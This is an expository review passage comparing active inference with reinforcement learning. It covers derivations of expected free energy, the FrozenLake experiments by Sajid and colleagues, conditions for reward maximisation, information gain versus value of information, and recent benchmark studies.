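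These large effects make a good practical case for the added terms, but they do not show that only G could produce the behaviour. These agents treat their beliefs about the layout as fixed while planning, so a planner that maximises only reward cannot account for how checking a rock now would help it choose later. A planner that took its own future learning into account could value the check for the reward it would eventually bring, without a separate term for information. Millidge and colleagues made the related suggestion that optimal exploration probably has to come from modelling learning over several connected time steps.

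### Do the formulas for G agree?

Deriving G also requires a settled definition of G. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* examines four formulas from the 2022 textbook on active inference: risk over observations plus ambiguity, risk over states plus ambiguity, one with information gain and pragmatic value, and one with expected energy and the entropy of predicted states. Champion and colleagues asked whether one of these could serve as a definition from which the other three follow.

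To keep the algebra correct, they separate a forecast distribution, which holds the agent's predictions, from a target distribution, which holds its preferences. They first define expected free energy as risk over observations plus ambiguity. The form with information gain follows exactly from this definition. The other two forms follow only as upper bounds, and only if observations depend on states in the same way in the target as in the forecast. Millidge and colleagues had treated the versions with preferred states and preferred observations as mathematically equivalent.

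Minimising the upper bound does not necessarily minimise G, although Champion and colleagues say it will. An agent choosing among a handful of policies needs to rank them correctly by G, and the bound can rank them differently if the gap between the bound and G varies from policy to policy.

The condition on the target also limits the preferences an agent can have. The earlier agent feels warmth 90% of the time when the heat source is hot and 10% of the time when it is cold. Its preferred probability of warmth must be an average of these two figures, weighted by how strongly it prefers a hot source, so it can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A modeller cannot set it to 0.99. The 2026 journal version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* adds that the restriction disappears when each state produces its own distinct observation. But the agent can then always tell what state it is in, and active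 inference is mostly of interest when it cannot.

Champion and colleagues also try defining expected free energy as risk over states plus ambiguity. This definition has a justification in the literature, but it yields only the form with entropy and expected energy. It does not yield the two formulas that use preferences over observations, including the one modellers usually cite to explain curiosity. The definition that covers all four formulas lacks a rigorous justification.

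### The path-integral derivation

The main answer from the theory's defenders draws on physics. Millidge and colleagues had already objected to an earlier attempt, which derived G from a quantity called the Gibbs free energy, because the Gibbs free energy would then need its own justification. In 2023, Friston and his co-authors published a path-integral formulation of the free energy principle, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories of a system instead of to its states at one moment. The next step in the derivation is to determine which trajectories of action are most probable.

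Its core can be put in the notation of discrete models. Let P describe how the system and its surroundings actually behave, and let π be a course of action. Averaging over the states and observations that accompany π, the rules of probability give

−ln P(π) = E[ln P(s | π) − ln P(o, s)] + E[ln P(o | s, π)] − E[ln P(π | o, s)]

The first average has the same form as G, but the preferences are replaced by P(o, s), the distribution of states and observations typical of the system. The other two averages measure randomness in what the system senses and does. If there is none, both are zero, and −ln P(π) = G(π). The most probable course of action is then the one with the lowest G. G already includes information gain, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate bonus.

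This derivation goes beyond the reductio because it produces a particular formula, but it depends heavily on the absence of randomness. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* likewise notes that the proposed use of the free energy principle to unify the formulas applies to systems without random fluctuations. In the usual discrete models, observations depend only on the hidden state, so removing the randomness from observations makes ambiguity zero. This excludes, for example, a cue that is wrong one time in ten. With no ambiguity, G and the FEEF are equal, so the derivation gives no reason to prefer G in the cases where the two differ.

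The derivation also turns preferences into a summary of what the system usually encounters, which an observer can work out only from its behaviour. That is enough for the free energy principle, but in a process theory, an agent also has certain preferences, computes G for its options and acts on the result. A system could follow the trajectories with the lowest G without computing G.

So G follows from the principle for an idealised class of systems, and modellers who use it for noisy observations are making a further choice. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, replaces G with a single KL divergence, which the agent minimises in both perception and action. For perception, this divergence is the same as variational free energy, while for action it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term.

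## How does active inference differ from reinforcement learning?

Even if G does not follow from the free energy principle, it could still be a good objective for an agent. The natural comparison is with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience how to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number the agent receives in each state. The agent acts on a state-action policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, and the value function scores that rule by the total reward the agent can expect from state s at time t until the final step T:

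v(s, t) = E[R(sₜ₊₁) + … + R(s_T) | sₜ = s]

If there is no final step, researchers discount later rewards to keep the sum finite.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, base the approach on the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sajid and colleagues object that this is circular, because it says that someone goes out for coffee because coffee is rewarding, and we know it is rewarding because they go out for it. Prior preferences in active inference are circular in the same way whenever a modeller infers them from behaviour.

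### Maximising reward and matching a distribution

A reward maximiser and an active inference agent can choose differently even when they start from the same utilities, which a softmax turns into prior preferences. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B has 0, which gives preferred probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. One action always produces A, while another produces A 88% of the time and B otherwise. The reward maximiser takes the first action because its expected utility is 2, compared with 1.76 for the second. If the active inference agent can see its state directly, ambiguity is zero and expected free energy (G) equals risk. The first action then has a G of 0.127, but the agent prefers the second, which has a G of zero because its outcomes match the preferred distribution.

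According to Sajid and colleagues, an agent that maximises reward tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas one that matches a distribution visits outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. They add that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match a target distribution. The two agents disagree less as the stakes grow. With utilities of 20 and 0, G is about 2 for the gamble and almost zero for the sure action, so both agents choose the sure action.

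The frameworks also differ in where goals come from. In the usual account of reinforcement learning, reward is a signal from the environment. In active inference, it is one more observation, which an agent may or may not prefer, so two agents in the same environment can have different goals. Changing a goal therefore means changing the environment in reinforcement learning and changing the agent in active inference, a difference that Sajid and her co-authors call philosophical. In practice, a programmer still has to choose the numbers that define the rewards or preferences.

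### The frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared the two frameworks directly on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment. The agent starts in a corner of a 3 by 3 grid and has to reach a Frisbee without falling into a hole. The Frisbee is on square 6 and the hole on square 8, or the other way round. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves.

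The active inference agent's model had 18 hidden states, one for each combination of the nine squares and the two possible layouts. Its preferences were 4 for a positive score and −4 for a negative one, and it carried its beliefs from one episode to the next. A second version had no preferences.

Two of its rivals used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other acted randomly at first and gradually stopped doing so. The third, a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, kept probability distributions over how the lake works and where the reward is. In each episode it drew 50 possible lakes from these distributions, solved each one and averaged the results.

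The researchers ran 200 trials of 500 episodes, first with a fixed layout and then with the Frisbee and the hole swapping places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

| Agent | Average score, fixed lake | Average score, swapping lake |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, declining randomness | 80.44 | 65.13 |
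| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

After each swap, the active inference agent failed once and then recovered. The reinforcement learning agents needed about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap. The Bayesian agent took longer to recover from each later swap, because it had accumulated more evidence for the old layout.

The large gap in the last column comes from what the researchers built into the agents. The active inference agent's model contained a variable for the layout, so it could detect a swap from a single failure. The Bayesian agent had no such variable and had to unlearn where the reward was. Any agent whose model included both layouts, and which guessed in the first episode and failed once per swap, would average 99.9 in the fixed lake and 98.9 in the swapping one, almost exactly the scores in the table. Sajid and her co-authors concede that the Bayesian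 agent might do as well with additional design choices. The experiment shows the advantage of a suitable model but gives no reason to think that minimising G produced that advantage.

### What agents do without rewards

In a separate run with 100 agents and 100 episodes, Sajid and colleagues removed all rewards and preferences. The active inference agent scored 44.00 for reaching the Frisbee, the Bayesian agent 39.94 and the Q-learning agent 0.00. With no rewards to learn from, the Q-learning agent went round in circles until it ran out of moves. The other two agents' scores reflect only how often their exploration happened to end at the Frisbee, since neither was looking for it.

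Without rewards, the Bayesian agent explored almost as much as the active inference agent, although Sajid and her co-authors treat such exploration as a distinctive strength of active inference. When they rewarded the Frisbee and penalised the hole, the two agents were again nearly identical, scoring 99.52 for active inference and 99.77 for the Bayesian agent. When they penalised the hole but did not reward the Frisbee, all three agents scored zero. Either square could have been the hole, and the active inference agent's curiosity did not outweigh the penalty, so it avoided both.

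The agents then learned their own preferences. Each agent began with equal counts for all outcomes, added to the count of whatever it observed, and used the resulting distribution as its preferences. An agent that fell into the hole stayed there for the rest of the episode and kept observing the same outcome. Some agents therefore learned to prefer holes, while others that happened to reach the Frisbee learned to prefer that. Agents that were also learning how the lake works explored at first but went straight to the hole after five trials.

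These agents succeeded by the researchers' standard because they settled into a consistent way of behaving. The researchers acknowledge that a designer with a particular task in mind would not want an agent to develop "ulterior motives".

### Do preferences avoid badly specified rewards?

A designer can get a reward function wrong without noticing, and an agent that maximises it may then do something nobody wanted. Sajid and colleagues say that active inference "bypasses this problem" by using prior preferences instead. Their own hole-seeking agents are a good reason to doubt this. A designer can also get preferences wrong, and preferences that the agent learns reflect its own experience, which may have little to do with what the designer wanted.

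Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, say that setting prior preferences in active inference is the same problem as designing rewards in reinforcement learning. Many modellers make the final goal the preferred observation at every time step. Shin and colleagues consider this too crude for most tasks because the near and distant future call for different preferences. Their method learns preferences from expert demonstrations, and it performed comparably to traditional inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

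*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives a more careful defence, arguing that the reward function in standard reinforcement learning lies outside the agent's inference, so the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether that function is correct. In active inference, preferences are part of the generative model, so the agent can learn their parameters along with the rest of the model.

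This is a difference in design, but learning the right preferences still requires evidence about what people want. Demonstrations can provide some of that evidence, and a reinforcement learning agent can use them too, as the comparison by Shin and his colleagues illustrates. De Vries also hopes that engineers will eventually need to specify only high-level constraints, such as the end states they want from a cleaning robot, but they would still have to get those constraints right.

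### When active inference maximises reward

If preferences can stand in for rewards, one can ask when an active inference agent would collect as much reward as possible. The usual standard is Bellman optimality. A state-action policy is Bellman-optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state at any time. Backward induction is one way to find such a policy. It picks the best action for every state at the last decision, then uses those choices to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

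In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved when active inference is Bellman-optimal. They assume that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, and that its preferences are concentrated entirely on the trajectories with the most reward. Under these assumptions, standard active inference, which compares fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman-optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, which plans a response to each possible observation, is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon. If states are hidden, the agent's inference about them must also be exact.

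Concentrating the preferences has the same effect as raising the utilities without limit in the example with outcomes A and B. Information gain then only breaks ties between actions that are equally good for reward. The proof therefore covers the case where information gain, the most distinctive part of active inference, has almost no influence on what the agent does.

### Information gain and the value of information

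Outside that limit, the comparison depends on how a reward maximiser treats information. In principle, it does not need an exploration bonus. If it is uncertain about its state, it can treat its own beliefs as the state and plan over how they will change. The best policy for this enlarged problem is called Bayes-optimal, and an agent that follows it will seek information whenever the information leads to more reward later. However, such a policy is usually very hard to compute.

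Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compared this ideal with the standard form of active inference. Wei, who works at VERSES, a company that develops active inference software, describes three agents:

- The Bayes-optimal agent maximises reward and plans for the fact that it will learn from future observations.
- A naive agent also maximises reward, but plans as if it will never update its beliefs.
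- The active inference agent plans in the same way as the naive one, but receives an extra reward for information gain.

The value of information is how much more reward the Bayes-optimal agent can expect than the naive one. Wei derives a bound on the reward that the active inference agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, and argues that information gain helps reduce this loss by approximating the value of information.

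The hungry agent from the earlier sections, with its 90% reliable cue, shows how good this approximation is. Food has a utility of 2, an empty side −4 and everything else 0. With two moves, the naive agent sees no benefit in the cue and expects a total utility of 0 at best. The Bayes-optimal agent plans to read the cue and follow it, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so the value of information is also 1.4. The information gain is positive too, at 0.368, so the active inference agent also reads the cue.

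If an empty side instead has a utility of −20, following the cue yields −0.2 on average, so the agent should stay away from both sides whatever the cue shows. The cue now has no value to a reward maximiser, but its information gain is still 0.368, and an active inference agent would rather read it than wait. Information gain doesn't measure whether a change in the agent's beliefs will affect its decisions. Wei likewise warns that information gain can distract an agent from collecting reward.

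For a reward-seeking task, then, information gain is a substitute for planning over future beliefs and takes less computation. It works well when most of what the agent can learn is useful. Defenders of active inference could reply that knowledge often becomes useful later, beyond the agent's planning horizon, though this depends on which tasks agents face. They could also reply that animals are curious even about useless facts, which experiments could test.

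### Active inference as a convex problem

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, treat G as a problem in optimisation. They let the agent choose a state-action policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, and hold its model of the world constant while it plans. Each state-action policy determines how likely the agent is to be in each state and take each action at each step. Written in terms of these probabilities, and leaving out a constant, G becomes

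G = expected cost − entropy of the predicted states

The preference term is linear in the probabilities, like an ordinary reward. The entropy term is nonlinear, but it makes the objective convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Researchers call this kind of problem a convex Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case without the entropy term.

The agent can therefore minimise G by solving a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. In each round, it gives every state a temporary reward:

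reward = expected log preference − ln(probability of reaching the state) − 1

It then adjusts its state-action policy to collect more of this reward, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. Milosevic and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the gap between the lowest G found so far and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/K.

Under the formula, a state becomes less rewarding the more often the agent plans to visit it, so an agent that matches a distribution does not aim only for its favourite state. In the example with outcomes A and B, an agent that reaches them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 gets the same temporary reward from both, so it has no reason to change those probabilities.

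The proof does not cover an agent that updates its model while it acts. Such an agent's actions affect the data it learns from, which in turn affects its later actions. Milosevic and his co-authors prove, under a smoothness assumption, that this loop has a fixed point, a state-action policy that another round of updating would leave unchanged. They do not establish whether the agent will reach this point or whether the point is stable.

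Their experiments are small. On a slippery 10 by 10 grid, where one state was hard to tell from its neighbours, their algorithm learned a model of the environment faster than two other methods of minimising G. It also beat an agent that maximised only reward, but the preferences in this test were uniform, so reward gave that agent no basis for choosing between actions.

### Does either framework contain the other?

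Sajid and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a limiting or special case of active inference, because removing information gain from G leaves expected reward. Conversely, Shin and colleagues show that −G behaves like a value function and obeys an equation very similar to Bellman's, so Q-learning and other standard algorithms can minimise G.

Both claims can be true because people define "reinforcement learning" differently. If a reward can depend only on the state of the world and the action, information gain is not a reward and active inference is a different problem. If a reward can also depend on the agent's beliefs, as in Wei's analysis, or on its state-action policy, as in the convex formulation, then active inference is a kind of reinforcement learning. Either way, which objective an engineer should use depends on how agents perform, not on whether one objective can be translated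 into the other.

### Performance on larger tasks

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. They tried to change this by combining active inference with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of total rewards an action could lead to instead of only the average. Their agent, DAIF, also learns to group similar states together in a compressed internal representation, but it does not learn a model of how the world changes.

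They tested DAIF on 19 control tasks, including some with soft robots and simulated animals. In some tasks, the agent saw only images. DSAC and DTD3 are distributional methods, DRND is designed for exploration, and DrQ-v2 is tuned for images. The table gives each method's average rank by final reward, where 1 is best.

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | not tested |
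| Simulated bodies (7) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | not tested |
| Simulated bodies, from images (5) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The comparison with DTD3 is the most informative because Akgül and colleagues built DTD3 as a version of DAIF without the active inference component. DAIF ranked higher in all three groups and took about 12% more computing time. However, ranks do not show the size of an advantage, and the researchers say that DAIF either outperforms the best existing methods or performs about as well as they do, depending on the task.

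It is also debatable how much of this success is due to active inference. The researchers construct DAIF's preferences from an ordinary reward function, and the agent does not calculate G or have separate terms for information gain and pragmatic value. Their derivation includes a term that favours varied actions, but the agent did better when they replaced that term with random noise. In a simpler grid world, DAIF beat its rivals when a single hidden dimension governed a two-dimensional environment, and performed about as well as they did when there was no such structure. This suggests that the gains come from the compressed representation, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent should minimise G.

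De Vries makes a different case for using active inference in robots. A conventional robot may combine separate modules for vision, planning and control, each of which can fail when a sensor drops out or the battery runs low. An active inference robot could do all of this with the same kind of local calculation, and could stop calculating at any moment and act on its current beliefs. But de Vries presents no benchmark comparisons and describes the engineering case as "largely unvalidated", since researchers have demonstrated most of these advantages only in small experiments.

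Better tests are beginning to appear. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) note that earlier active inference agents played Pong-like games on grids as small as 5 by 6. They ran more than 10,000 simulated agents on a version with continuous movement, noisy observations and optional image input. They compared these agents with a controller that calculates where the ball will land, not with a reinforcement learning agent. In most experiments they left information gain out of G, so the agents chose actions by pragmatic value alone.
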